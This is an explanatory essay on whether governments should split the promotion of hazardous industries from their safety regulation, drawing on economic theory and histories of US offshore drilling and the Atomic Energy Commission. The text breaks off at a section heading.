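# Separating the promotion of hazardous industries from their safety regulation

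## What does it mean to separate promotion from safety regulation?

Separating promotion from safety regulation means having one public body help a hazardous industry grow and a different one police its safety. The usual examples are nuclear power, offshore oil and civil aviation. States want these industries for their energy, revenue or transport, but a single failure in one of them can kill hundreds of people or pollute a coastline. In each industry, a single agency once did both jobs, and a government later tried to separate them. Officials and scholars still dispute whether that made anyone safer. The question arises again with artificial intelligence, because several governments have put their AI safety institutes (bodies that test advanced AI models, usually without power to compel companies) in ministries that also exist to grow the AI industry.

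The promotional function is a public body's task of developing an industry, which can include funding research, leasing the seabed, collecting royalties and speeding up permits. The safety-regulatory function is the task of setting safety rules, licensing, inspecting and punishing breaches. An agency has a dual mandate when lawmakers give it both tasks.

A law can make promotion a goal without using the word "promote". In the statute that governs drilling in US federal waters, Congress called for both the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore resources and environmental safeguards. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up after the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, saw the trade-off between developing those resources and protecting people and the sea as the regulator's central problem.

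The head of a regional drilling office might spend the morning auctioning the right to drill on blocks of seabed. Superiors will judge the official's year by how much the auction raises. That afternoon, an inspector calls from a rig where a safety valve has failed its test. Shutting down the rig would cost the operator money every day it is idle, delay royalties and perhaps make next year's bidders wary, while leaving it running would cause no loss on almost any given day.

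For nearly two decades before 2007, Chris Oynes held top posts, including regional director, in the Gulf office of the US Minerals Management Service (MMS). Mulligan's *Case Study* (2011) describes MMS officials like Oynes presiding over auctions of drilling leases, one of which brought in $824 million in 1997. Engineers in the same office approved drilling plans, and its inspectors inspected the rigs. Today a single US agency again handles both leasing and offshore safety. In August 2026 that agency, the Marine Minerals Administration (MMA), offered drillers more than 81 million acres of the Gulf, according to MarineLink's *81m Acres Opened in Gulf of America Lease Sale* (2026).

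### Why governments joined the two jobs

Dual mandates made sense at first because a new industry offers little to regulate until someone has built it, and the builder is often the state. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) managed the weapons programme, promoted civilian nuclear power and protected the public from its dangers at the same time, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016), part of the board's inquiry into the Gulf blowout.

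In a young industry, few people understand the technology, and most of them already work for whoever is developing it. Promoting an industry and regulating its safety also require much of the same knowledge. A geologist who can estimate how much oil lies under a block can help to judge the pressures a drill will meet there, so a government that splits the jobs must either hire two geologists or make two offices share one. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how the design of agencies affects their work, gives the general argument that tasks that help each other belong in one organisation, because its staff can pass information between them. Ben Bernanke made a similar argument to Congress in 2010 when he defended the Federal Reserve's double role as central bank and bank supervisor.

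A single office is also convenient. A company that needs a lease, a permit and an inspection would rather deal with one authority than with several that disagree, and better coordination can bring the government more revenue. Before 1982, the US Geological Survey and the Bureau of Land Management divided the offshore work. Official reviews documented turf disputes, duplication and delay, and critics said poor coordination lost the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year in oil and gas revenue. Carrigan and Poole present the creation of MMS as the remedy for these problems. The CSB puts more weight on James Watt, then interior secretary, who wanted to lease far more of the seabed. Both accounts can be true, since an office that ends coordination failures can also sell leases faster.

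Sometimes a government joins promotion and safety regulation in one agency after trying separation and disliking it, so a joined agency is not always an old arrangement left unreformed. The reasons for rejoining them tend to recur. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the order that created the MMA in July 2026, lists duplicated leadership, duplicated computer systems and the burden of coordinating two bureaus.

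### Degrees of separation

Governments can separate promotion from safety regulation to different degrees. One measure of the separation is how far up the government a dispute between the two must go before it reaches someone responsible for both the industry's growth and its safety.

The weakest form of separation changes only the agency's statute. Lawmakers delete the word "promote", but the same staff work under the same chief, who still settles disputes between growth and safety. The deletion can still matter at the margin, because officials lose a legal excuse for putting growth first and critics can cite the new text at hearings.

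An agency can also keep both jobs but assign them to *separate divisions*, each with its own chain of command, so that disputes between them go to the agency's head. Carrigan and Poole note that putting the divisions in different cities, hiring staff from different professions and using unconnected computer systems can separate them further. The effect depends a good deal on which promotional task is separated from safety regulation. MMS put revenue collection under one associate director and offshore operations under another, and only a few senior officials dealt with both. Carrigan and Poole cite this as a reason to doubt that the pursuit of revenue had weakened safety oversight. But the offshore operations division handled leasing, permitting and enforcement together, as Mulligan describes it. Inspectors were therefore separated from the staff who collected royalties but not from those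 who sold leases, so Carrigan and Poole's argument does not settle whether leasing weakened oversight.

Under *double reporting*, one agency answers to two ministries, for instance to the petroleum ministry for development and to the labour ministry for safety. The agency's chief is still responsible for both, but safety staff who lose an argument inside the agency can turn to a minister who has no production target to meet.

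With *separate agencies in one ministry*, each job has its own chief and staff, and disputes between them go to the minister or a deputy. After 2010 the US Interior Department gave offshore safety to a new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) and leasing to a Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM). The CSB compared the organisation charts and found that BSEE's director reported to the same assistant secretary as the head of MMS had. The legal change was even smaller, because the bureaus had only the powers that the interior secretary delegated to them. This arrangement is not obviously stronger than double reporting, in which one chief answers to two ministers. Which protects safety better presumably depends on whether the pressure to produce comes from the minister or from inside the agency. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling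 wanted a stronger separation, in which the safety agency would stay inside the department but have its own statute and a director serving a term of five or six years.

With *separate ministries*, no single minister settles conflicts between promotion and safety. Until 1977, the US mine inspectorate belonged to the Interior Department. After a string of disasters, Congress concluded that the department was pursuing maximum production and moved the inspectors to the Department of Labor, whose main business is protecting workers. Conflicts between coal output and safety measures such as roof supports then became disputes between two cabinet members.

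An *independent commission* has no minister directly above it. Its several members decide together and usually serve fixed terms. The model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work. Congress gave it five members appointed from both parties and its own research budget, according to the NRC's history of the split. When such a commission and the promoting ministry disagree about a plant's safety, the commission can decide, at least in law.

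Separating promotion from safety regulation does not remove the conflict between them, because a president or parliament still wants both oil and safe rigs. Carrigan and Poole observe that organisations have fewer missions at lower levels of the hierarchy, and that nearly every ministry is broad enough to contain some that compete. Splitting an agency moves the trade-off up to people who may see it more clearly or may have less time for it.

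The six cases compared here cover most of the range.

| Case | Year | Trigger | Body before | Body after | Degree of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | 1974 (in effect January 1975) | Loss of trust in the regulator | Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for safety; a research and development agency, later part of the Department of Energy, for promotion | Independent commission |
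| British offshore oil | 1991 | Piper Alpha platform disaster, 1988 | Department of Energy | Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace regulator, for safety | Separate ministries |
| US aviation | 1996 | ValuJet 592 crash, 1996 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | FAA, without the duty to promote | Change of wording |
| Norwegian petroleum | 2004 | No disaster; a reform of state inspectorates | Norwegian Petroleum Directorate (NPD), reporting to two ministries | NPD for resources; Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA, now Havtil) for safety | Separate ministries |
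| US offshore drilling | 2010–11, reversed in 2026 | Deepwater Horizon blowout, 2010 | Minerals Management Service (MMS) | BOEM for leasing, BSEE for safety, a third office for revenue; BOEM and BSEE rejoined as the MMA in 2026 | Separate agencies in one ministry; since 2026 one agency, with revenue still apart |
| Japanese nuclear power | 2012 | Fukushima Daiichi accident, 2011 | Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, inside the industry ministry | Nuclear Regulation Authority | Independent commission, attached to the environment ministry |

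Four of the six changes came within about three years of a disaster. That complicates any later comparison of accident rates, because a disaster also frightens managers and brings new rules and new funding.

### Independent of whom?

People who call for an "independent regulator" may want it to be independent of the industry, of the ministry that promotes the industry, or of elected politicians. Putting promotion and safety regulation in separate organisations directly affects only the regulator's independence from the ministry.

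A regulator's independence from industry depends heavily on who its inspectors are, what they know and where they hope to work next. An MMS district manager in Louisiana, quoted by Mulligan, said of the office's staff, "Obviously, we're all oil industry." Almost all the inspectors there had worked for oil companies, and many had grown up with the people they inspected. Moving such an office to another ministry does not end those friendships. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public, can therefore happen at any degree of separation. Cutting off contact would be a poor remedy, because a regulator that never talks to the industry soon stops understanding the industry's equipment.

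Independence from politicians requires different tools. Carrigan and Poole list the common ones: a rule that a president or minister may dismiss the agency's leaders only for good cause, a board of several members, fixed terms, a balance of parties on the board, and income from fees. The first four limit the executive's control for as long as courts and lawmakers uphold them, but they don't limit the legislature's control over the budget. Fees can reduce that control, though the money then comes from the companies the agency inspects, and the legislature may still keep some control. When the CSB reported in 2016, the NRC had to recover at least 90 per cent of its funding from fees, but Congress still set the size of its budget.

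Separating a safety regulator from the body that promotes its industry can still leave it exposed to budget cuts and political pressure. The 1977 move took the mine safety inspectorate away from the ministry that wanted more coal, but it did not protect the inspectorate's budget. By the CSB's account, that budget peaked in 1979 and by 2007 had fallen 15 per cent after inflation, while US coal output in 2007 was nearly double that of 1973. Offshore, BSEE no longer sold leases after the breakup of MMS, but at hearings in 2012 members of Congress repeatedly pressed its director about the slow pace of drilling permits.

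It is harder to decide whether a regulator should be independent of politicians than whether it should be independent of the industry. Voters can remove politicians but not commissioners, so insulating a regulator from politicians makes it less accountable. Legal protections let a regulator resist politicians whom companies have won over, but they also keep elected officials from correcting a regulator that companies have won over.

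Formal arrangements are a rough guide to how a regulator behaves. Carrigan and Poole report a study of US agencies by Kirti Datla and Richard Revesz, who found no legal feature shared by all the agencies that lawyers class as independent, and they suggest treating independence as a matter of degree. Faisal Naru and William Below, of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, go further in The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence*, arguing that a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent in practice than one outside it, though they name no example. They focus instead on moments when pressure on a regulator peaks, such as when an election coincides with a jump in oil prices and a change at the head of the agency.

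## Why might an agency that promotes an industry neglect its safety?

An agency that both promotes an industry and regulates its safety can neglect safety even when its staff are honest and want nobody hurt. A major reason is that their superiors can see the results of promotion more easily than the results of safety work. A minister knows how much a lease auction raised on the day it closes, but nobody can identify which blowouts inspectors prevented.

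Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here a legislature or minister) delegates work to an agent (the official who runs the agency) and can observe only part of what the agent does. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when the agent has several tasks and the principal can measure some of them better than others. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to drill the tested skills and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, a factory worker paid by the piece may make more pieces of worse quality, or wear out a shared machine.

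In the main version of the model, how burdensome the agent finds its work depends only on the total attention it gives to all tasks together. An hour on safety is as burdensome as an hour on production, so the agent spends each hour on whichever task brings the higher reward. If production earns a reward and safety earns none because nobody can measure it, the agent gives all its attention to production.

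The obvious fix is to reward safety results as well, but in the short run those results are mostly luck. With a single measured result, the agent's payoff in the model is

expected pay − cost of effort − ½ × r × α² × σ²

where α is how strongly pay depends on the measured result, σ² is the variance of the luck in that result, and r is the agent's dislike of risk. A year without a disaster says very little about the quality of regulation, so σ² is large, and a strong reward would mostly pay or punish the official for chance. The principal may do better to weaken the reward for production. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a flat wage can be the best contract even when one task has a good measure, provided the agent will do some work without a bonus.

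They also found that if two people can share the work, the principal can remedy this problem by giving one of them the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other the remaining tasks, with weak rewards. For governments, this favours a separate safety agency whose head is not judged by oil production or revenue.

But even an agency with no industry to promote has some tasks that are easier to measure than others. Carrigan and Poole report that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, for example, has traditionally spent much more time on rules against accidents than on rules against long-term health risks, because accidents are easier to identify. A new offshore regulator could likewise spend its time on inspections, which are easy to count, and miss a badly designed well.

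### From employees to agencies

Biber (2009) argues in *Too Many Things to Do* that the theory applies to agency heads even though they don't earn commission on leases, because Congress has cruder ways to reward or punish them, such as changing an agency's budget or powers or calling its head to an unpleasant hearing. Biber expects agencies to do badly at "secondary goals" that interfere with the main one and that outsiders find hard to measure. This can happen even if officials share Congress's goals. Congress can't be sure that they do, so it watches the results it can measure, and officials respond to that.

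An agency could in principle avoid neglecting safety by finding a better way to measure it. For a hazardous industry, it might use a precursor indicator, which counts events such as gas leaks that can lead to a disaster. Biber doubts that many agencies will make the effort, and uses the US Forest Service to explain why. The law required the service to look after wildlife and recreation as well as timber, but its foresters' training and culture centred on timber, and it was slow to collect information about anything else. As timber grew more valuable, the service increasingly reopened land that it had closed to logging. In 1964 Congress took away its power to create or abolish wilderness areas.

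Biber also raises the possibility that Congress wants the imbalance. The statutes called for many uses of the forests, but members of Congress used the budget to ask for higher timber sales. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, similarly argues that political and public preferences help set priorities inside agencies with several jobs. Where those preferences are the cause of the neglect, splitting the agency does not change them.

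Conflicting duties can also confuse an agency's staff. Carrigan and Poole use the term "priority goal ambiguity" for the leeway officials have in deciding which goal comes first. The former US Immigration and Naturalization Service had to remove illegal immigrants and help bring in foreign farm workers, and its staff had low morale. People who can't tell what their agency is for tend to work less hard and to treat similar cases differently. Confusion should weaken promotion as well as safety, whereas under Holmstrom and Milgrom's account promotion should thrive at safety's expense.

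### A worked example

A hypothetical example illustrates how far the incentives can go wrong, and how splitting the agency can overcorrect them. Suppose the head of a joint agency has ten units of effort to divide between promotion and safety. Each unit of promotion is worth 3 to society and also 3 to the head, because the minister notices growth. Each unit of safety work cuts the chance of a major accident by 0.2 percentage points. The harm from an accident would be 2,000 to society, including deaths and ruined fisheries, but only 500 to the head, who might lose a job and a reputation.

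A unit of safety is therefore worth 0.002 × 2,000 = 4 to society, but only 0.002 × 500 = 1 to the head. Society would do best with all ten units on safety, for a gain of 40. The head values a unit of promotion at 3 and a unit of safety at 1, and so spends all ten on promotion, for a gain of 30.

Agency heads are unlikely to learn from experience that they are neglecting safety, because most will retire before there have been enough accidents to show it. Suppose ten units of safety work would cut the yearly risk of an accident from 4 per cent to 2. Without that work, an accident would happen every 25 years on average instead of every 50.

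Suppose the legislature instead gives the ten units to a separate official whose only job is safety. Each unit is still worth only 1 to the official, but the official has no better use for it, so he or she puts all ten into safety and society gets 40.

The result changes if extra safety reviews delay projects. Suppose the delay from each safety unit after the sixth causes the industry a loss of 5, which makes each of those units a net loss of 1 for society. The best plan is then six units of safety and four of promotion, worth 24 + 12 = 36. The separate safety head bears none of the loss from delay and still does all ten units, which leaves society with 40 − 20 = 20. Stopping at six would have been worth 24 even if the other four units had produced nothing.

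| Use of the ten units, with delay costs | Safety units | Promotion units | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint head who loses 500 in an accident | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Separate safety head with all ten units | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Best plan | 6 | 4 | 36 |

With these numbers, the over-careful agency serves society worse than the neglectful one. But that ranking depends on the assumed loss from delay. If the loss were 2 per unit instead of 5, the safety head's ten units would be worth 32, and separate agencies would serve society better than the joint one.

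The legislature could reach 36 in two ways. It could split the agency and give the safety office six units and the promotion office four, but it would have to know in advance that six is the right number. Or it could keep one agency and make its head care more about accidents. If the head's loss from an accident exceeds 1,500, the head will value a unit of safety more than a unit of promotion. A head who bore the full loss of 2,000 and also answered for delays would choose six units without being told to. But no penalty makes an official feel the loss of a hundred lives, and the official may have left before the accident happens.

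Scholars and critics disagree about whether real safety regulators behave like the one in the example. Since the early 1980s, the White House budget office has reviewed draft regulations, partly out of concern that single-mission agencies ignore the costs they impose. Biber notes that some scholars doubt that these agencies ignore those costs. Critics of the NRC have accused it of being too cautious.

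### Capture, and a second pair of eyes

Nobody in the worked example takes the industry's side, but theories of regulatory capture start from the suspicion that somebody will. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, allow for a regulator who identifies with the industry, and treat public hearings as a chance for watchdog groups to push back. In economists' models, a company often captures regulators by rewarding them, perhaps with the prospect of a job, for withholding information that would hurt it.

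*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows how having several regulators can make it harder for a company to bribe them into silence. A single regulator with all the information knows what its silence is worth to the company and can demand a bribe to match. If two regulators each have only part of the information, neither knows what the other has found, so neither knows what its own silence is worth. To be sure the company will accept, each has to ask for a bribe low enough to be worth paying in every case. The government can more easily outbid these smaller bribes with rewards for honest reporting. The result depends on both regulators choosing to ask for less rather than risk a refusal.

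Laffont and Martimort's model supports splitting promotion from safety only indirectly, because it divides regulation itself among several regulators. A government that separates promotion from safety often leaves just one agency watching safety and gives the other a different job. A company then gains as much as before from the safety agency's silence, unless the promotion agency also sees the safety data and has some reason to disclose them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which nobody takes bribes, even weighs against sharing regulation among several agencies, since it makes each task the responsibility of just one agent.

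A second regulator can also help a government keep its commitments. An operator that has spent a billion dollars on a platform will ask for easier terms, and two agencies are harder to persuade than one. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) explains that multiple regulators exist because governments have a limited ability to commit themselves. In that model, having multiple regulators also makes the use of resources less efficient.

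Claims that an industry has captured its regulator are hard to prove. After the 2010 Gulf blowout, critics said that MMS had become lenient because fees from oil companies helped to fund it. But Carrigan and Poole point out that the fees came from leases that were not yet producing. Refusing companies permission to produce would have brought the agency more money, so this incentive favoured strictness. Friendships and shared careers in the Gulf offices could still have made inspectors more lenient, however their salaries were funded.

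### Opposed advocates

Separation might also give decision-makers better information. Suppose a minister must decide whether to let a company drill, and asks one official to look for reasons on both sides. The minister can't see how hard the official searches and can reward only the decision that follows. An official who has found a strong reason to drill has little to gain from looking for an equally strong reason not to, because the two would cancel out and leave the minister no nearer a decision than if the official had done nothing. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) shows that two officials can solve this problem if each gains only when the decision goes a particular way, as lawyers do in court. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of that work, finds that partisan agents also cost less to hire than impartial ones.

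The argument depends on a third party who hears both sides and has time to understand them. It therefore fits separate ministries, whose disputes go to a cabinet, better than it fits an independent commission that makes the final decision itself. Each side also has a reason to hide evidence that hurts its own case.

A government can also bring in an advocate for a neglected goal without splitting the agency. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydroelectric dams, had long put quick approval ahead of environmental protection. In 1986 Congress made it take the comments of fish and wildlife agencies more seriously. According to Biber, *Public Agencies As Lobbyists* (2005), by Freeman and J.R. DeShazo, found that FERC then consistently attached more environmental conditions to licences, and that this coincided with greater participation by the wildlife agencies.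 *Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001), a separate analysis of 933 recommendations on 72 dam projects, also found that the law substantially changed FERC's decisions, while the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect. These findings concern FERC's decisions and don't show whether the rivers fared better.

Biber argues that the deciding agency can ignore another agency's comments, and that agencies often dislike criticising one another in public. Congress can instead let the commenting agency veto anything below a minimum standard, leaving the deciding agency free to pursue its main goal above that standard. A safety regulator that licenses projects for a separate promotion ministry works in much the same way. Vetoes are more forceful than comments, but they can cause more delay and litigation.

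### The case for one agency

Someone can accept most of this and still oppose splitting joint agencies. Carrigan finds that joint regulators do worse on average, but still concludes that combining the jobs is sometimes better, because conflicting goals can involve overlapping tasks. Selling leases and preventing blowouts are conflicting goals, for example, but the same geologist can work on both. Whether to combine the jobs depends on whether the benefit of sharing this work outweighs the agency's tendency to favor the measurable task, and the answer can differ between industries.

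The 2010 debate over the US Federal Reserve's double role in monetary policy and bank supervision shows how hard the balance is to judge. Bernanke defended the double role, but critics argued that the Federal Reserve had failed to stop Lehman Brothers from hiding debts, and that a central bank might set monetary policy to protect struggling banks it was supposed to supervise. Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve but created a vice chairman to oversee it. It moved consumer protection into a bureau that is formally part of the Federal Reserve but has its own presidential appointee in charge. Carrigan notes that this kind of internal separation also hinders the sharing that justified a joint agency.

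If separate agencies handle promotion and safety, someone still has to settle the trade-offs between them. Biber thinks it would be "just plain silly" to give logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land to four agencies, because they would need a coordinator, who would face the same conflict that the split was supposed to end. For a hazardous industry, the coordinator is usually a minister or a cabinet. The head of a joint agency can ask the geologist and the inspector together what another week of testing would achieve. A minister is more likely to have an hour to read two memos, each leaving out what the other side needs. A split can also bring duplication and turf disputes, as happened in US offshore oil before 1982.

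This argument is strong when the joint head has good reasons to care about both goals. With the incentives in the worked example, the same head would settle the trade-off quickly but wrongly, and outsiders might never learn of it. Carrigan and Poole note that splitting an agency makes each part's work easier for politicians to see. Some scholars even defend duplication because a second agency may catch what the first misses.

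### What each theory predicts

Most of these theories predict that a joint agency will neglect safety to some degree, so evidence of neglect does little to show which theory is right. Their predictions differ more about how well the agency promotes the industry and what happens after the agency is split.

| Theory | Under a joint agency | After a split |
|---|---|---|
| Effort follows measurement | Promotion goes well; safety work that nobody can count suffers, even with honest staff | Safety gets more effort, though countable inspections may crowd out harder work; better precursor indicators would help even without a split |
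| Confused goals | Staff do both jobs badly | Both jobs improve |
| Capture | Leniency follows close ties with companies | Little changes if the same inspectors move across; a second body with its own access to safety data helps |
| Opposed advocates | Decision-makers hear one blended view | More evidence and more open disagreement reach whoever decides |
| Political preference | The agency favours whatever politicians reward | Pressure for output continues through budgets and hearings; safety improves only if politicians' wishes change |
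| Costs of a single mission | The agency takes delay into account | The safety agency demands precautions that cost more than they are worth |
| Benefits of joint work | Inspectors and developers share data and experts | Work is duplicated, information goes missing and more disputes reach ministers; safety itself may get worse |

Several of these explanations can apply to the same agency. A split could free inspectors from revenue targets but also cut them off from the best geologists, and accident figures would show only the net effect. Budgets, staff records and the history of particular disputes are therefore often more informative than the number of disasters. If an agency kept the same inspectors and budget but began refusing permits soon after leaving the promoting ministry, that would support the measurement theory and weaken the case for capture through personal ties. If it became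 stricter only after lawmakers doubled its budget, the extra money may explain most of the change.

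## Why did the United States break up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974?

By the early 1970s many Americans no longer trusted the AEC to judge the safety of an industry it was also promoting. That distrust helps explain why Congress gave nuclear safety its own agency, but it doesn't explain the timing as well. In 1974 the White House was looking for a way to reorganise energy research after the Arab oil embargo.

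The AEC's dual mandate dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, in which Congress ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, trace the hurry to build a civilian industry mostly to the Cold War, because officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get there first. (Both men wrote as historians on the NRC's staff, which gave them good access to the records and perhaps some reason to think well of the AEC's successor.)

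Utilities hesitated to build reactors because early ones would cost more than coal plants and an accident could ruin their owners. Congress's powerful Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, kept demanding faster progress. In 1956 two of its members introduced a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants itself, and Congress narrowly defeated it. AEC Commissioner Willard Libby worried that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

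That same year a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder makes more fuel than it uses by turning common uranium into plutonium, but engineers knew much less about it than about reactors cooled by ordinary water. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it didn't have enough information to say the plant would be safe there. While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the utilities settle the safety questions before running the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily issue a permit on those terms, but said that waiting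 might delay "a very important program".

Walker and Wellock conclude that AEC officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that someone would build the reactors. This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, because the commissioners could show Congress a finished reactor but not a well-founded doubt about safety.

After the quarrel, the Joint Committee's staff considered whether promotion and regulation should go to separate agencies. They advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Instead, Congress made the expert panel a statutory body in 1957 and required the AEC to publish the panel's advice and hold a public hearing on every reactor.

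### Separation inside the agency

The AEC then tried to separate promotion and regulation within the agency. In 1961 the commissioners took the regulatory staff away from the general manager, who ran the agency's daily operations, and had the staff's director, Harold Price, report directly to them. In 1962 they set up licensing boards, each made up of two technical experts and an AEC hearing examiner. They also barred the regulatory staff from discussing pending cases privately with the boards or the commissioners.

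In 1963 the regulatory staff moved from AEC headquarters to an office 18 miles away. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, gives a shortage of space as the direct cause, though the move also suited the policy. Other AEC offices regarded regulation as a backwater, and Walker found that they saw some advantage in keeping the regulators isolated, few and overworked. In 1971 the agency had about 7,000 staff, of whom 540 were regulators.

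The same five commissioners still had final responsibility for both promotion and safety. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC from 1961 to 1971, estimated in 1967 that they spent about a sixth of their time on regulation. The hearings probably reassured few objectors, because companies went to a hearing on a construction permit only after settling their differences with the regulatory staff. People who came to oppose a plant therefore found the regulators and the company arguing the same side.

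The regulators' lack of control over research was a more serious gap. Price's staff had to decide whether a reactor was safe, but another part of the AEC, whose main job was developing new reactors, controlled the research. This was the Division of Reactor Development and Technology, which ran the experiments Price's staff needed and divided up the research money.

### The emergency cooling affair

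In 1966 and 1967 American utilities ordered 51 reactors, many of them four or five times as powerful as any then running, and their size created a new danger. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. With small reactors, engineers had trusted the containment building, the heavy shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. The larger cores would give off more heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment to match. In October 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melted core might break through. Protecting the public now depended on the emergency core cooling system, which would pump in fresh water after a pipe break to keep the core from melting.

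Engineers had little experimental evidence that these systems would work. The AEC hoped to get it from the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small reactor in Idaho from which researchers would deliberately let the coolant escape. By early 1970, officials did not expect the main tests until late 1974, but the AEC had already approved construction of dozens of large plants.

Part of the trouble was money. Milton Shaw, who ran the reactor development division, was under pressure from the commissioners and the Joint Committee to produce a working breeder, which Seaborg called "a priority national goal". The White House budget office would not pay for everything, so Shaw cut safety research on ordinary water-cooled reactors to fund the same kind of research on breeders. Annual spending on water-cooled reactor safety fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968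 and 1971. Breeder safety research received $7 million in fiscal 1970, roughly the amount cut from water-cooled reactor research.

Walker and Wellock say that this diversion took money from LOFT. In his longer account, however, Walker says that LOFT's own funding rose slowly, and he doubts that tight budgets were the main cause of its delay. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, managed the project badly. In 1967 the AEC changed the experiment's purpose to include emergency cooling, and the redesign stopped nearly all construction for two years. Shaw's strict quality standards slowed it further. The budget cuts did clearer damage to other experiments, some of which the AEC suspended or ended.

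In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four "semiscale" tests to help prepare for LOFT. They heated a model core electrically, let the cooling water escape as it would through a broken pipe, and then injected emergency water. High steam pressure in the vessel blocked the incoming water, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

The model was a poor copy of a power reactor. Its core was 9 inches long instead of 144, and it had a single cooling loop while commercial reactors had two to four, which left the water fewer routes to the core. So the tests did not show that real emergency systems would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, so it cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict how real systems would perform.

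Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had also found a problem with the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel. If the cladding shatters and the core collapses, water can no longer circulate through the core. Manufacturers said that cladding would hold at temperatures up to 2,700°F, but in the Oak Ridge tests it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

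Price set a task force to work under Stephen Hanauer, a nuclear engineer who advised him. Hanauer learned that researchers had taken the semiscale model apart to build a better one and now had no money to put it back together. Eight of the twelve people working on LOFT support in Idaho were about to lose their jobs. Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

The AEC meanwhile kept the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee, though the law required it to keep the committee fully informed. Seaborg wrote to the committee's chairman only after two members had heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* published the story on 26 May 1971. On 19 June, before Hanauer's task force had finished, the AEC issued interim criteria that took effect immediately. Operators had to show that, after a loss of coolant, the cladding would stay below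 2,300°F and cool before it became brittle. They also had to assume that emergency water injected while the reactor was still losing pressure would miss the core, as it had in Idaho.

The criteria imposed real restrictions. Complying with them would cut peak power at two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida by an estimated 7 or 8 per cent. The regulatory staff believed that the criteria would keep plants safe while research continued, and Walker notes that the technical questions eventually proved solvable. The AEC's conflict of interest is easier to see in the timing of the criteria. Officials wanted an answer ready for a Joint Committee hearing on 22 June and for the licensing boards, which had more than 50 plant applications coming. They also feared that a dispute over safety would hurt the breeder reactor, which President Nixon had endorsed on 4 June.

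The haste did not help. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, passed on his staff's doubts that the temperature limit would prevent brittleness in all conditions. In December the licensing board for the Indian Point II plant in New York announced that the uncertainties left it without enough information to grant a licence. The AEC ended up holding 135 days of hearings on emergency cooling, then made small but important changes to the criteria.

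### Conflict of interest or shortage of staff?

Critics saw the affair as proof that the AEC could not both promote and regulate nuclear power. But its regulators were also overworked. Between 1965 and 1970, their number grew by about 50 per cent while their licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent, leaving each with nearly five times as much work. The average construction permit review lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months. An independent regulator with the same staff would have had the same backlog, and a budget office looking for savings during the Vietnam War might well have refused it money too.

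Still, the AEC caused part of this shortage itself. The budget office largely determined how much the agency could spend, but the AEC had much more control over how to divide the money, and it put the breeder ahead of tests that its own regulators wanted. Overwork also doesn't explain why officials hid test results from Congress. A separate regulator might also have been tempted to hide them, to avoid embarrassment and licensing delays, but it would have had no breeder programme to protect. I doubt that each failure had a single cause, but the shortage probably explains most of the backlog, and the dual mandate much of the neglect of research and some of the secrecy.

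Industry capture is a weaker explanation. The AEC's regulators kept reactors out of large cities, demanded stricter standards for pressure vessels and proposed cutting permitted radioactive emissions by a factor of about 100, all against the industry's wishes. Reactor manufacturers thought much of the safety research unnecessary, but the drive for the breeder reactor came largely from the commissioners and the Joint Committee. Splitting the agency could free the regulators from the commissioners' ambitions for the breeder, but members of Congress could still demand faster licences.

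### Calvert Cliffs and a change of course

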